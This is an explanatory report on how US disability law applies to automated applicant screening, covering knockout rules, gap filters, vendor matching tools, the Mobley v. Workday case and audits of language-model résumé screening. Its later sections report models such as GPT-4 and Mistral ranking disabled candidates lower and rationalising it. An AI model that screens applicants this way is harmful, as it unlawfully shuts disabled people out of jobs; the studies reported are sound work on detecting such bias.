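# How automated applicant screening should handle disability accommodation and atypical candidates

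## How software screens applicants, and what disability law asks of it

Applicant screening systems consist of software that filters, scores, ranks, tests or interviews job applicants, and the human steps around that software. Some employers build their own, while many others license one from a vendor, a company that builds or runs the system for them. Employers adopt these systems to save time, to make selection more objective and sometimes to reduce bias. Every system is designed around assumptions about applicants, such as that they have a continuous work history, type at an ordinary speed and speak in a way that a microphone picks up clearly. An atypical candidate is an applicant whose history or way of answering doesn't fit those assumptions. Disability is a common reason, but years spent caring for a parent, in prison or in another trade can produce a similar record.

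The main US federal law on disabled job applicants is the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 (ADA). Its Title I covers employers with 15 or more employees, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces it against private employers. In May 2022 the EEOC published *The Americans with Disabilities Act and the Use of Software, Algorithms*, which explained how Title I applies to hiring software. The agency has since withdrawn that document, but it never had the force of law, and the statute and regulations behind it remain in place.

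### From application form to hiring decision

In *EEOC and DOJ Put Employers on Notice of Algorithmic Discrimination Risks*, a commentary for the privacy group EPIC, Geoghegan and Winters (2022) noted that it was unclear which hiring tools companies use, which are most common and how they work. A common screening sequence has seven stages, though many employers use only two or three of them.

Screening starts with the application form, where the applicant enters work history, qualifications, licences and availability. The software checks some of those answers against knockout rules, which are fixed conditions that reject an application automatically. The output is yes or no. Employers usually write these rules themselves on the vendor's settings page, and often nobody looks at the rejected applications.

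Next, a parser sorts the résumé into fields (employers, job titles, dates, skills), and a matching program compares those fields with the job description and produces a score. In the simplest versions, the program counts keywords. The employer supplies the job description and perhaps some weights, but the parser and scoring model belong to the vendor, so the employer may have little idea why one résumé scored 71 and another 48. Small parsing errors can have large effects. For example, if the parser cannot read a date range, the applicant may wrongly appear to have a gap in employment.

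Some employers use a chatbot at this point, or in place of the form. It asks candidates about their qualifications in a text conversation and rejects those who do not meet preset requirements, so it often works as a set of knockout rules. The employer sets the requirements, and the vendor decides how the chatbot words its questions and interprets unexpected replies.

Applicants who get through may then have to take an online test or play a game. Their answers, and in many games also their speed and accuracy, are used to score their personality, aptitude, cognitive skill or "cultural fit". The vendor designs and scores the test, while the employer picks it from a catalogue and sets the pass mark. In Emotify, a current test from the vendor Criteria Corporation, candidates interpret facial expressions and match them to descriptions of emotions, according to the ACLU (2026). The ACLU, a civil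 liberties organisation, has asked California's Civil Rights Department to investigate the company.

In a video interview, the applicant answers set questions on camera or talks with an AI interviewer that bases its next question on the last answer. The software analyzes the sound, picture and usually a transcript, then produces a rating, a summary or both. In 2022 the EEOC described interview software that evaluated candidates on their facial expressions and speech patterns. Employers normally approve the questions, and the vendor's model scores the interview.

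Ranking software then combines the earlier results into one ordered list. The employer decides how far down the list its staff will read. If the recruiter opens only the first 50 files, the person in 300th place is effectively rejected, even though no rule rejects them. Finally, a recruiter or manager chooses among the remaining applicants, often with the software's scores and summaries on the screen. The employer formally has complete control over this stage, but the recruiter cannot correct a mistake about an applicant whose file never reached them.

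The EEOC concluded that an employer is in many cases responsible for a screening tool even if a vendor designed or administers it. Title I bars an employer from taking part in a contract that has the effect of subjecting its applicants to disability discrimination, and the U.S. Code counts an employer's "agent" as an employer. If an applicant tells the vendor that a medical condition makes a test difficult, and the vendor does nothing, the employer is likely to be liable even if it never heard about the problem.

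### Who is disabled, and who is qualified

Title I protects a "qualified individual" from discrimination on the basis of disability. The law defines both "qualified individual" and "disability" more broadly than everyday usage suggests.

Under the EEOC's *Regulations to Implement the Equal Employment Provisions of the Americans with Disabilities*, a person has a disability if they have a physical or mental impairment that substantially limits a major life activity, such as seeing, walking, concentrating or the working of the immune system. A person also has a disability if they have a record of such an impairment, or if an employer regards them as impaired and acts on that belief, whether or not it is correct. An employer's belief does not count if the impairment is both transitory and minor.

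The regulations set a low threshold for disability. An impairment that comes and goes counts if it would be substantially limiting when active. The benefit of medication, hearing aids and most other remedies is disregarded, but the benefit of ordinary glasses is not. Someone with a learning disability may qualify despite an excellent degree, because reading takes them extra time or effort. Deafness, blindness, autism, cancer, diabetes, epilepsy, major depression and post-traumatic stress disorder will virtually always meet the test. For screening software, the "record of" branch deserves more attention than it usually gets. A person who spent 2019 in cancer treatment and has been well since still has a record of a disability, which shows up as a gap in their résumé.

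A qualified applicant has the skill, experience, education and other job-related background that the position requires, and can perform its essential functions "with or without reasonable accommodation". Essential functions are the fundamental duties of a job, not its marginal ones. A duty may be essential because the job exists to perform it, because few other employees could take it over, or because the employer hires people for their expertise in it. The employer's own judgment counts as evidence, and so does a job description written before the employer advertised the post. A court or agency can also consider how much time employees spend on the duty, what would happen if nobody did it, and what past and present holders of the job have done. A list of requirements typed into a vendor's settings page is therefore some evidence of what the job demands, but not conclusive evidence.

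A reasonable accommodation is a change that lets a disabled person apply for or do a job on equal terms. It can apply to the hiring process (more time on a test, a version that works with a screen reader) or to the job itself (a quiet desk, a modified schedule). An employer never has to remove an essential function of the job or lower its production standards. It may also refuse an accommodation that would cause undue hardship, meaning significant difficulty or expense. Under the U.S. Code, that judgment depends on the accommodation's cost, the employer's size and resources, and the kind of operation it runs. The same request could be an undue hardship for a firm of 20 people but routine for one of 20,000. People whom an employer merely regards as disabled are protected from discrimination but have no right to accommodation.

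### Three ways a tool can break the law

The EEOC grouped the likely violations under three heads, and a single tool can commit all of them.

An employer may fail to provide an accommodation that an applicant needs for the software to rate them fairly and accurately. The agency's example is a timed knowledge test that requires a keyboard or trackpad. An applicant with limited use of their hands will do badly on it however well they know the material. The employer would have to provide an accommodation, such as letting them answer aloud, or consider a different test of the same knowledge, unless that would be an undue hardship.

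Unlawful screen-out is the violation most relevant to automated systems. A tool screens someone out when a disability lowers their result on a selection criterion, or keeps them from meeting it, and they lose a job opportunity as a result. The EEOC identified several ways this can happen. The disability can make the measurement inaccurate, as when software infers problem-solving ability from the speech of an applicant with a speech impediment. It can create circumstances the designers never considered, as when a chatbot treats a break from work for medical treatment as disqualifying. It can also prevent the person from taking the assessment at all.

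The remaining violation is asking improper medical questions. Before making a conditional job offer, an employer may not ask questions likely to reveal a disability or conduct a medical examination, and using software to do either breaks the same rule. Even an applicant without a disability can be a victim of this violation.

Most of the EEOC's practical advice concerned screen-out. It urged employers to choose tools that directly measure abilities truly necessary for the job. Comparing an applicant's personality with that of the firm's successful report writers, for instance, is a poor way to find out whether the applicant can write reports. The agency also suggested telling applicants in advance what a tool measures and how, since people who do not know about a tool cannot ask for an alternative.

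### The screen-out test and the employer's defence

Under 42 U.S.C. 12112(b)(6), an employer discriminates if it selects people by a standard, test or other criterion that screens out, or tends to screen out, a disabled person or a class of disabled people, unless it can show that the criterion, as the employer uses it, is "job-related for the position in question" and "consistent with business necessity". For the defence in section 12113(a), the employer must also show that reasonable accommodation could not have enabled the person to perform as the criterion requires. A separate defence covers safety requirements.

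According to the EEOC's *Appendix to 29 CFR Part 1630*, the agency's commentary on its own regulations, criteria that screen out disabled people unintentionally need the same justification as any others. Under the appendix, a criterion that excludes a disabled person must concern an essential function of the job to meet the "business necessity" standard. Even then, the employer cannot use it against someone who could satisfy it with an accommodation.

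An office hiring a clerk might use a knockout rule that rejects anyone without a driving licence. If an applicant cannot hold a licence because she has epilepsy, the rule denies her the opportunity because of her disability. The office could argue that the rule is related to the job, since its clerks occasionally run errands by car, but errands are a marginal part of the work, so this defence should fail. An employer hiring a delivery driver would have a much stronger case, because driving is an essential function of that job. The software would apply the same rule in both cases, and only somebody who knows the job can tell them apart. This is a good reason to check each knockout rule against the essential functions of each post before switching it on.

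The words "as used by" the employer matter when an employer buys a test from a vendor. Vendors often describe a test as validated, meaning that evidence meeting professional standards shows it measures or predicts something important for a job, but that evidence is about applicants in general. The EEOC gave the hypothetical example of an employer that requires a score of 90 percent on a video game that measures memory. The game may measure memory accurately in most people, but it would still reject a blind applicant with an excellent memory who cannot see the screen.

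Designers commonly build screening tools to predict how someone would perform under typical working conditions, but a disabled employee may be entitled to accommodations that change those conditions. In another of the agency's examples, an applicant with post-traumatic stress disorder scores badly on a test of ignoring distractions. The prediction may be right for an open-plan office but wrong for the same person with noise-cancelling headphones, which the employer might have to allow. Making the tool more accurate under ordinary conditions would not fix this, because it would still be predicting performance without the accommodation.

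Employers still have considerable discretion in setting standards. The EEOC said it did not intend to second-guess business judgments about production standards, and it expected that such standards would generally survive challenge. It also observed that, under an older law with a similar provision, disputes over selection criteria often ended with an accommodation that kept the criterion but gave the individual another way to meet it.

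### Why good group averages are not enough

Many employers already test their hiring tools for bias, usually by race and sex. The law behind those tests is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. It can make a practice that is neutral on its face unlawful if the practice disproportionately harms a protected group (a "disparate impact"), unless the employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, a challenger can point to an equally effective alternative that does less harm.

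The usual measure compares the rates at which groups are selected. In an example from the EEOC's *Select Issues* (2023), 80 White and 40 Black applicants take a personality test scored by an algorithm. The test advances 48 of the White applicants (60 percent) and 12 of the Black applicants (30 percent), so the Black selection rate is 50 percent of the White rate. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 80 percent suggests a substantial difference that the employer ought to examine. The EEOC called this a rule of thumb, and courts sometimes prefer tests of statistical significance.

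Suppose instead that 80 applicants without disabilities and 40 with disabilities play the memory game, and that 48 of the first group and 24 of the second pass. Both rates are 60 percent, so the ratio is 1 and an auditor looking for disparate impact would find nothing wrong. But one of the 16 disabled applicants who failed is the blind applicant with the superb memory. That person can still have a claim under the ADA, however well the deaf, diabetic or dyslexic applicants did, because the statute protects "an individual with a disability" as well as a class.

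The EEOC drew the same conclusion about tools that vendors advertise as "bias-free". The phrase typically means that the vendor compared average results across groups such as race and sex and adjusted the tool. The agency reasoned that a similar adjustment for disability could not guarantee that the tool would never screen out a disabled person, because each disability is unique. Vendors that test a tool on current employees also generally can't know which employees have disabilities, so they can't compare results by disability.

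Group statistics are still useful. A low pass rate among autistic applicants would be strong evidence that a test tends to screen out a class. But an employer can infer very little about its exposure under the ADA from a good overall rate. The remedies also differ. An employer that finds a disparate impact by sex will usually have to change the tool for everyone, whereas it may be able to fix a screen-out problem just by giving one person a different assessment.

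Title VII's disparate-impact rules are also under political attack. In June 2026 the Department of Justice's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional, and by October the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to rescind its decades-old hiring guidelines, as reported in Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The June opinion doesn't change Title VII itself or end private lawsuits, according to Zheliabovskii (2026), in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*. The screen-out test is less exposed to this dispute because Congress wrote it into the ADA, and because the Uniform Guidelines, the EEOC's 1978 rules for judging hiring tests under Title VII, have never applied to disability.

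Public employers face the same obligations. The Department of Justice's *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and Disability Discrimination in Hiring*, published the same day as the EEOC's document and still online in July 2026, addresses state and local governments. In one of its examples, a state transportation agency that designs its hiring technology to be fair to blind applicants may still violate the ADA if the technology discriminates against applicants with autism or epilepsy. The department also warned about tools that compare applicants with an employer's current successful staff. Employers have historically excluded disabled people from many jobs, so the comparison group may contain few or none of them.

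### The same gap without a disability

Suppose four applicants each have a two-year gap in their work history. One was being treated for depression, one was looking after a sick father, one was in prison, and one left nursing and learned to program. A rule that rejects any gap longer than a year rejects all four. Only the applicant treated for depression has a screen-out claim under the ADA.

Title I gives the carer some protection. It prohibits an employer from rejecting an applicant because of the known disability of someone with whom the applicant has a relationship. In the EEOC's *Questions & Answers* on this provision, an employer breaks the law if it turns down the best-qualified programmer because he mentioned a disabled child in the interview and it expects him to miss work. But the provision applies only if the employer knows about the disability and acts on it. A filter that only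 calculates the time between two dates has no information about a relative's disability, so the provision will seldom apply to it. The carer also has no right to an accommodation, because Title I reserves accommodations for people who have disabilities themselves.

A prison sentence is not a disability either. Some former prisoners will have a claim on other grounds. For instance, the EEOC's regulations keep people with a history of drug addiction within the definition of disability if they have completed rehabilitation and no longer use drugs illegally. The rest have to rely on other protections, which have recently weakened at the federal level. In October 2026 the EEOC revoked its guidance on employers' use of arrest and conviction records, according to Law360's *EEOC Eliminates Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance*. Career changers have no special protection.

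For these applicants, the case for better treatment rests mainly on accuracy and fairness. A filter that rejects a competent programmer because she used to be a nurse makes a bad prediction that hurts both her and the employer. Other laws may help in some cases. Title VII could apply if a rule against employment gaps rejects women at a much higher rate than men because more women left work to care for relatives, and some state laws go further than federal law. Title I gives a person without a disability no claim over an accommodation that someone else received, but it allows employers to offer everyone the same second look.

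All four files show the same two missing years. If the employer asks why, some applicants will probably disclose medical information, which the employer is not allowed to seek before a conditional offer. Because the employer cannot safely find out which gaps come from a disability, its only way to protect the applicant who has a legal claim may be to change how the software treats gaps for everyone.

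## Employment gaps and unusual careers in résumé filters and matching

Software finds an employment gap by subtracting dates. *Quantifying the Impact of Human Capital, Job History, and Language Factors* (2021), a large-scale analysis of résumés, defined a gap as the number of months between the end of one job and the start of the next. Small changes to that definition change who counts as having a gap. Under this one, a woman who left her last job a year ago and has been ill ever since has no gap, because she has no next job. A filter that counts the months since the last job would flag her but not a man who was out of work for all of 2019 and has been employed since.

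### How an unusual history loses points

A knockout rule is the bluntest way to penalise an employment gap. The employer sets a limit, such as six months, and the software rejects every applicant whose gap exceeds it, regardless of the rest of the application. Applicants with unusual histories can also lose points in systems with no explicit rule about gaps.

Recency weighting, which counts recent experience more than old experience, can lower the scores of candidates with employment gaps. Suppose a program halves the value of a year's work for every three years that have passed since. Two bookkeepers each have six years of experience, but he is still working and she stopped two years ago. Each year of her experience is two years older than his, so her experience score is 0.5^(2/3), or about 63 percent, of his. Her score would be just as low if she had spent those two years in another trade.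 Employers sometimes choose such weights themselves. In Workday's *Create Candidate Rating Template* (2024), a guide for administrators of its human-resources software, the administrator picks which fields count towards a candidate's rating and enters a weight for each.

Missing information can hurt an applicant as much as an employment gap. The vendor UKG calculates a match score as a weighted average of scores for skills, education, work experience and licences. An application with no skill information gets a skills score of 0 percent, so an empty field has the same effect as a lack of skill. The field may be empty only because the parser could not read that part of the résumé.

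Layout and wording can affect screening results even when the facts in a résumé stay the same. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations and wrote each résumé in five forms. One form turned bullet points into paragraphs, and another imitated jumbled parser output. Six small open language models scored every résumé separately, and the researchers then compared candidates in pairs. When both candidates in a pair switched to the same new form, the result changed in 28 to 46 percent of comparisons, depending on the model. The researchers broke down the results by type of change for one model, and jumbled layout changed the most comparisons, at 47 percent.

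The candidates were synthetic, and the models were much weaker than the best current ones. A changed result could also correct an earlier mistake. Still, an applicant who organises her résumé by skill instead of by date to make a gap less noticeable takes a risk if a model like these screens it.

Job titles cause trouble for people who have changed careers. Oracle's *Understand Top Candidate Suggestions* lists four things its software rates: the title and description in the candidate's profile, skills, years of experience and most recent education. A nurse who has retrained as a programmer may do well on education and badly on title. Military veterans have a similar problem. Joseph Fuller of Harvard Business School told the Harvard Gazette (2021) that employers miss veterans because they describe their skills in words that don't match the keywords in the job description.

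Newer matching programs compare meanings instead of keywords. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) described a pipeline that they consider representative of current products. A language model first sorts the résumé and the job description into structured fields. An embedding model then converts each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The program calculates the cosine similarity of the two vectors, **a** and **b**, as (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|), and ranks applicants by the result, which is close to 1 when the vectors point in nearly the same direction.

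Matching résumés to job descriptions by the cosine similarity of their vectors helps a veteran whose résumé says "logistics" where the employer wrote "supply chain". It helps less when a former nurse applies for a software job. Most of her résumé is about wards and patients, so its vector will tend to point away from the job's, even if the few lines on programming show that she can do the work. Cosine similarity measures how similar two documents are, which is only a rough guide to competence.

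Finally, a model may learn from earlier decisions. UKG's tool learns from which candidates recruiters move forward. If those recruiters have usually passed over people with gaps, the model can learn to do the same from employment dates or from a proxy, a recorded fact that correlates with having a gap. Training on current staff carries the same risk for gaps as it does for disability, because an employer that has always filtered out people with gaps will have few of them on staff. The next round of hiring will then add more of the same data.

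### Workday's Candidate Skills Match

In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant accuses Workday of discrimination by race, age and disability. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (May 2025) quotes Workday's account of one of its matching tools, Candidate Skills Match. The software extracts skills from the employer's job posting and from the application or résumé, then determines how far the two sets match. It reports the result to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair", "low", "pending" or "unable to score". Employers can turn the tool on or off.

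Workday's customer guide also says that applications get more weight if they include the skills the employer has marked as required. As described, the tool compares skills rather than dates, so a gap alone should not lower the score. Applicants whose skills come from another trade, or who describe them in unfamiliar words, are more at risk of a lower score.

The court was not persuaded by Workday's argument that it does not "recommend" or "screen out" anyone, and said that a person with a "low" score could count as having been denied a recommendation. It left open whether every score below "strong" counts as a denial, and told the two sides to work out which scores do. The plaintiff also alleges that algorithms used with another Workday tool learn only from an employer's current staff. Workday's lawyers replied that this tool merely connects employers to other companies' AI.

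The court did not discuss what employers do with applicants marked "unable to score". The software applies this label when it cannot judge a candidate, instead of giving a low score. This is better than UKG's 0 percent only if somebody then reads the file. A recruiter who filters the list to show only "strong" and "good" applicants will never see the unscored ones, and will probably not notice that they are missing. If the software could not read a résumé because of how an applicant's assistive technology produced the document, that applicant may have been screened out because of a disability.

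Dayforce's *View Candidate Grades* describes an icon meaning "Candidate could not be graded", which may appear when the system has no résumé or profile information for someone. Recruiters can filter candidates by grade and replace grades they disagree with, but the replacement option doesn't help an ungraded applicant unless a recruiter opens the file. An employer could avoid this problem by requiring a person to read every ungraded application before closing the vacancy.

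"Pending" presumably means that the software has not finished, so a recruiter who starts interviewing before the scores arrive may overlook people only because of a processing delay.

Workday has since changed how another of its products, HiredScore Spotlight, grades applicants. *Concept* (2023), Workday's help page on HiredScore grades, says that an A means a candidate meets or exceeds the basic requirements and a D means the candidate does not meet them. Recruiters can use the grades to decide whom to review first. In August 2026, Workday announced that a language model would check each qualification separately against the parsed résumé, explain each result plainly and set the final grade.

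Having a model assess each requirement separately might suit atypical candidates better than a single similarity score, because a recruiter can see which requirement somebody supposedly failed. But the model still works from the parsed résumé, so it misses any experience that the parser lost. And if an employer lists "continuous employment for the last three years" as a qualification, a more capable model will enforce it more reliably.

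### How employers, recruiters and language models treat gaps

The best-known figures on gap filters are old. They come from a survey of 2,275 executives in the United States, Britain and Germany, conducted in January and February 2020 for *Hidden Workers*, a 2021 report by Fuller, Raman and colleagues for Harvard Business School and the consulting firm Accenture. Among employers whose recruitment software ranked or filtered candidates, 48 percent said that, for middle-skill jobs, it filtered out people with employment gaps of more than six months.

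Fuller said more broadly in the Harvard Gazette interview that half of US companies have such a filter, but the survey does not support that. Only 63 percent of the employers used recruitment software, and 94 percent used it to rank or filter candidates for these jobs. If the second figure refers to employers with the software, about 28 percent of all the employers surveyed, across three countries, had a gap filter (0.63 × 0.94 × 0.48). That is still a lot of employers, but the survey predates the pandemic and the use of large language models in hiring, so it is poor evidence of what employers do in late 2026.

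Employers told the researchers that people with more recent experience are more likely to have better professional skills. Yet 94 percent agreed that their hiring process at least sometimes filters out middle-skills candidates who could do the job but don't match the exact criteria, and 88 percent agreed about high-skills candidates.

The report's separate survey of 8,720 workers found that people who described themselves as long-term unemployed had applied for an average of 44 jobs in five years and received 1.2 offers, compared with 25 applications and 1.7 offers for all workers who had applied for jobs. Résumé filters that screen out gaps could explain the difference, but so could human recruiters who dislike gaps, or the long-term unemployed applying for less suitable jobs.

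Economists test how employers respond to unemployment by sending them fictitious résumés that differ in how long the applicant has been out of work, then counting the replies. Some of these experiments have found large differences in callbacks. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026), an audit study of other kinds of discrimination, cites a warning by the economists Jarosch and Pilossoph that a large difference in callbacks need not produce an equally large difference in who finds work, because missing an interview changes the outcome only if the interview would have led to an offer.

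Data on real job seekers suggest that callback rates decline fairly gently as unemployment lengthens. *Duration Dependence and Job Search over the Spell* (2025) used activity reports from job seekers in Sweden and found that the callback rate fell by 7.7 percent for natives and 9 percent for non-natives over the first 12 months of unemployment. For natives, this was a drop from about 27 callbacks per 100 applications to about 25. This was not an experiment, and people who are still unemployed after a year may differ from those who found work sooner. The data also cannot separate recruiters' decisions from those made by filters. Even so, the decline is far smaller than the effect of a six-month knockout rule, which rejects every applicant whose gap exceeds that limit.

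There is much less evidence about language models. In *BiasLab*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked ten models whether they agreed that a candidate with an employment gap performs as well on the job as one without. They also tested the opposite statement, repeated both in 12 languages and collected 720 answers per model. On a scale from −2 to +2, where positive numbers favour candidates with gaps, every model scored above zero, from 0.34 for DeepSeek V3.2 to 1.78 for GPT-5.2. Three of the models disagreed that such candidates perform worse but did not agree that they perform equally well.

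These are opinions, though, and the models did not score any résumés in the experiment. A model can respond that gaps don't matter and still give a lower score to a résumé that has one, especially if the employer asks for "recent, relevant experience". Guey and colleagues also reported that they knew of no published study establishing whether people with gaps perform equally well once hired, so the models' opinions concerned a question that researchers have not settled.

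The obvious way to test how models treat employment gaps is to give them pairs of résumés that are identical except for a gap. No good audit of this kind from 2025 or 2026 has come to light for gaps, career breaks or non-linear careers. It would not be hard to run one. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 language models for racial bias with 24,024 paired job postings per model, and the same design would work for a two-year break. The pipeline of Yashwant and colleagues generates matched résumés automatically, but it varies only sex or gender, age, place of residence, language and signs of disability.

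General improvements in accuracy may not have solved the problem. Castleman and Shen (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, built pairs of résumés in which one candidate was known to be better qualified and found that many models could not consistently choose that candidate.

### A gap rule applied to 1,000 applicants

In this invented example, 1,000 qualified people apply for a job, and 100 of them have a disability as the ADA defines it, including those with only a record of one. Among the disabled applicants, 40 percent have had an employment gap of more than six months, compared with 15 percent of the others. The employer's software rejects everyone with such a gap.

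| Invented figures | Disabled applicants | Other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 100 | 900 |
| Rejected by the gap rule | 40 | 135 |
| Passed by the gap rule | 60 | 765 |
| Pass rate | 60% | 85% |

Disabled applicants pass at about 71 percent of the rate for other applicants. This is below the four-fifths mark, but the employer is unlikely to notice because it does not know which applicants are disabled.

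Not all of the 40 have a claim. Suppose 30 of them stopped working because of a disability, perhaps for surgery or during a severe depression, while the other 10 were made redundant or stayed at home with small children. Each of the 30 can argue that the rule screened them out because of their disability. The employer would then have to show that the rule is job-related and consistent with business necessity, which would be difficult because they can all do the job.

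The other 10 are disabled, but their disabilities did not cause their gaps. They might argue that the rule tends to screen out disabled people as a class, which the statute also covers, but they would have trouble showing that they lost the opportunity because of a disability.

The rule was just as inaccurate for the 135 applicants without disabilities, but they have no screen-out claim because the ADA provision protects only disabled people.

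### The dispute over the EEOC's example

The gap rule in the invented example works like the chatbot in the EEOC's withdrawn 2022 guidance. The chatbot uses a simple algorithm that contains no information about health, and it rejects every applicant who reports significant employment gaps, including one who stopped working for medical treatment.

Paretti, Ray and Mrkonich, lawyers at the employment law firm Littler, objected in *EEOC Issues Guidance on Artificial Intelligence and Americans with Disabilities Act Considerations* that the EEOC seemed to ignore that many if not most employment gaps probably have nothing to do with disability.

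They are probably right about the facts. In the invented example, 145 of the 175 rejected applicants, or 83 percent, had gaps for reasons other than disability. But the rule rejected disabled applicants at more than two and a half times the rate of other applicants, and the screen-out test depends on why a particular person lost the opportunity. The 30 people whose disabilities caused their gaps therefore have the same claim whatever their share of the rejected applicants.

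The objection is stronger as a point about workload. To protect those 30 without asking anyone about their health, the employer would have to drop the rule for all 175 and consider 1,000 files instead of 825. For most employers, this 21 percent increase is a modest burden if software handles the next stage, but a noticeable one if people do.

Paretti and colleagues also asked whether a chatbot may invite an applicant to explain a gap, a question the EEOC had left unanswered. Before a conditional offer, an employer may not ask a question that is likely to reveal a disability. The three lawyers argued that a broad question about a gap is not likely to do so, because people leave work for so many reasons. In the invented example, 30 of the 175 people asked, or about one in six, would have to mention a medical reason, withhold it or lie. It is debatable whether that makes disclosure "likely",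 but an employer can avoid the issue by asking about skills instead of absences.

### When recency is a fair criterion

Some jobs do depend on what an applicant has done recently. A nurse whose licence lapsed during a long illness, for example, can't lawfully work as a nurse until she renews it. The fair criterion in this case is a valid licence. A rule against employment gaps would reject a nurse who kept her licence current through two years away, and it would pass one who let hers expire while she worked continuously as a receptionist. A licence rule also needs careful wording because, unless the job starts immediately, the employer probably needs to know whether the applicant will hold a valid licence on her first day of work, not on the day she applies.

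Fast-changing skills are a harder case, because there is often no certificate to check. An accountant who has been away for three years may not know the current tax rules, and a programmer may not know the tools that an employer now uses. The employers in *Hidden Workers* were reasonably concerned about this, but employment dates are a weak measure of whether someone's skills are current. The accountant may have taken a refresher course last month, while a rival with no gap may have spent the same three years on payroll and never opened a tax return. A gap filter would then choose the rival, even though a short exercise on current tax rules would show that the accountant knows them better.

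Fuller and colleagues similarly urged employers to replace "negative" software filters, which exclude people for lacking a degree or having an employment gap, with "affirmative" ones that look for the skills and experience the job requires. This fits the EEOC's advice to measure necessary abilities directly. It also gives carers, former prisoners and career changers the same opportunity as disabled applicants, without requiring anybody to explain their past.

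A skills check takes time to write and complete, and a timed or badly designed one can screen out disabled people in new ways. The employer should give it to everyone who reaches that stage. If only people with gaps have to take it, disabled applicants will still face a barrier more often than others, though a smaller one than before.

An employer could reasonably give some weight to recent practice in jobs where skills fade with disuse and no short exercise can show whether they have, provided that a person considers what the applicant has done to keep up and whether a period of supervised work would be enough. The employer would also need evidence that time away affects performance in that job. An employer that has always rejected people with gaps will not have this evidence, because it has never seen how they perform.

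## How language models rate résumés that mention a disability

An employment gap can only suggest a disability, but some applications mention one outright. A cover letter may say that the applicant uses a wheelchair, an applicant may disclose a disability on a form that asks, or a résumé may list a scholarship for deaf students. Researchers have sent applications like these to employers for decades, and they now run similar tests on language models.

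### How human employers respond

For *The Disability Employment Puzzle* (2018), Ameri, Schur and colleagues sent applications from fictitious, well-qualified people to 6,016 advertised accounting jobs. A third of the cover letters disclosed a spinal cord injury, a third disclosed Asperger's syndrome and the rest mentioned no disability. The researchers chose these conditions because neither should make someone a less productive accountant. Applications that disclosed a disability drew 26 percent fewer expressions of interest from employers.

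The gap was concentrated among experienced applicants. Half of the résumés described novices just out of college, and half described certified accountants with six years of experience. Among the experienced applicants, those with disabilities were 34 percent less likely to get a response, according to Rutgers, where most of the researchers worked. The gap was also concentrated among private firms with fewer than 15 employees, which Title I of the ADA does not cover. That may mean the law helps, though small firms differ from large ones in other ways.

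The experiment covered one occupation and two conditions, and it measured first responses, not job offers. The working-paper version, by Ameri, Schur and colleagues (2015), describes a Belgian experiment with 768 vacancies in which applicants who disclosed blindness, deafness or autism also fared worse, with a 47 percent lower response rate. In an older French experiment, highly qualified applicants without a disability were 1.78 times as likely to get a positive response as those with paraplegia. The ratio was 3.2 among moderately qualified applicants, so better qualifications went with a smaller gap in France, unlike in the American study.

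### GPT-4 and disability-related honours

*Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test on a language model. The researchers gave GPT-4 two versions of a real computer science student's CV and asked it to rank them for a research post at a software company. One version had four extra items that each mentioned a disability: a leadership award, a scholarship, a place on a panel and membership of a student association. The researchers ran ten comparisons for each of five named conditions and ten more using only the general word "disability".

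They then repeated the test with a customised GPT-4. Its instructions described an expert in inclusion who knew about disabled people's experience and promoted fair hiring.

| Disability mentioned in the longer CV | Times ranked first by plain GPT-4 (of 10) | Times ranked first by instructed GPT-4 (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Unspecified "disability" | 5 | 10 |
| Blindness | 5 | 8 |
| Cerebral palsy | 2 | 5 |
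| Depression | 2 | 2 |
| Deafness | 1 | 9 |
| Autism | 0 | 3 |
| Total (of 60) | 15 | 37 |

The longer CV contained everything in the shorter one plus four achievements, so it should have ranked first every time. Plain GPT-4 ranked it first in only a quarter of the comparisons. Its explanations often described the research on the longer CV as narrower, although both CVs listed the same research.

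An added honour changes more than disability status. It may also suggest that the candidate spends time on campaigning, or that her interests lie outside the job. Glazko and colleagues partly addressed this by adding the same four items without any mention of disability. The CV with these items came first in all ten comparisons when they had no theme, in six when they had an athletics theme, and in seven when they had a Seattle theme. Some of the remaining comparisons were ties.

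So GPT-4 gave less credit to themed honours in general, and the results for blindness and unspecified disability (five out of ten) are too close to the athletics result to show much by themselves. The results for autism and deafness are harder to attribute to that general tendency. But the researchers ran these extra tests on a later version of GPT-4, which weakens the comparison.

The instructions produced a statistically significant improvement only for deafness and unspecified disability, and had no effect for depression. The design also can't distinguish fairness from favouritism, because the longer CV was always the better one, and a model that automatically preferred any candidate with a disability would have got a perfect score.

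This experiment is now mainly of historical interest. It used one CV, one job and a model that is several generations old. GPT-4's ratings were also erratic. In three out of ten comparisons between identical CVs, it did not return a tie.

### The voluntary disclosure form

Many online applications include a form that asks whether the applicant has a disability and lets them decline to answer. Employers may not ask about disability before a job offer, but the form relies on a narrow exception for voluntary questions that support affirmative action. The answers are not supposed to affect who gets the job.

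Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, tested how language models choose between candidates when shown their answers to a question about disability. They created sets of three candidates with the same name, gender and race. One candidate reported a current or past disability, one reported none, and one declined to answer. The researchers told the model that all three had similar qualifications and asked it to pick one for a given job. The experiment covered 16 occupations and about 102,000 samples across GPT-4o-mini and four small open models.

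All five models chose the candidate without a disability most often. Llama 3.2 and Mistral preferred the candidate who declined to say whether they had one over the candidate who disclosed a disability, while GPT-4o-mini was least likely to choose the candidate who declined. When asked for a reason, Mistral suggested in one case that a candidate without a disability had built a career without needing accommodations and might therefore be more adaptable.

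These results probably exaggerate the effect in real screening. The models saw no résumés, and the form answer was the only difference between the candidates, so even a slight preference could decide nearly every choice. The prompt also included a long definition of disability listing dozens of conditions, which may have drawn more attention to the question. All five models were small and are now old.

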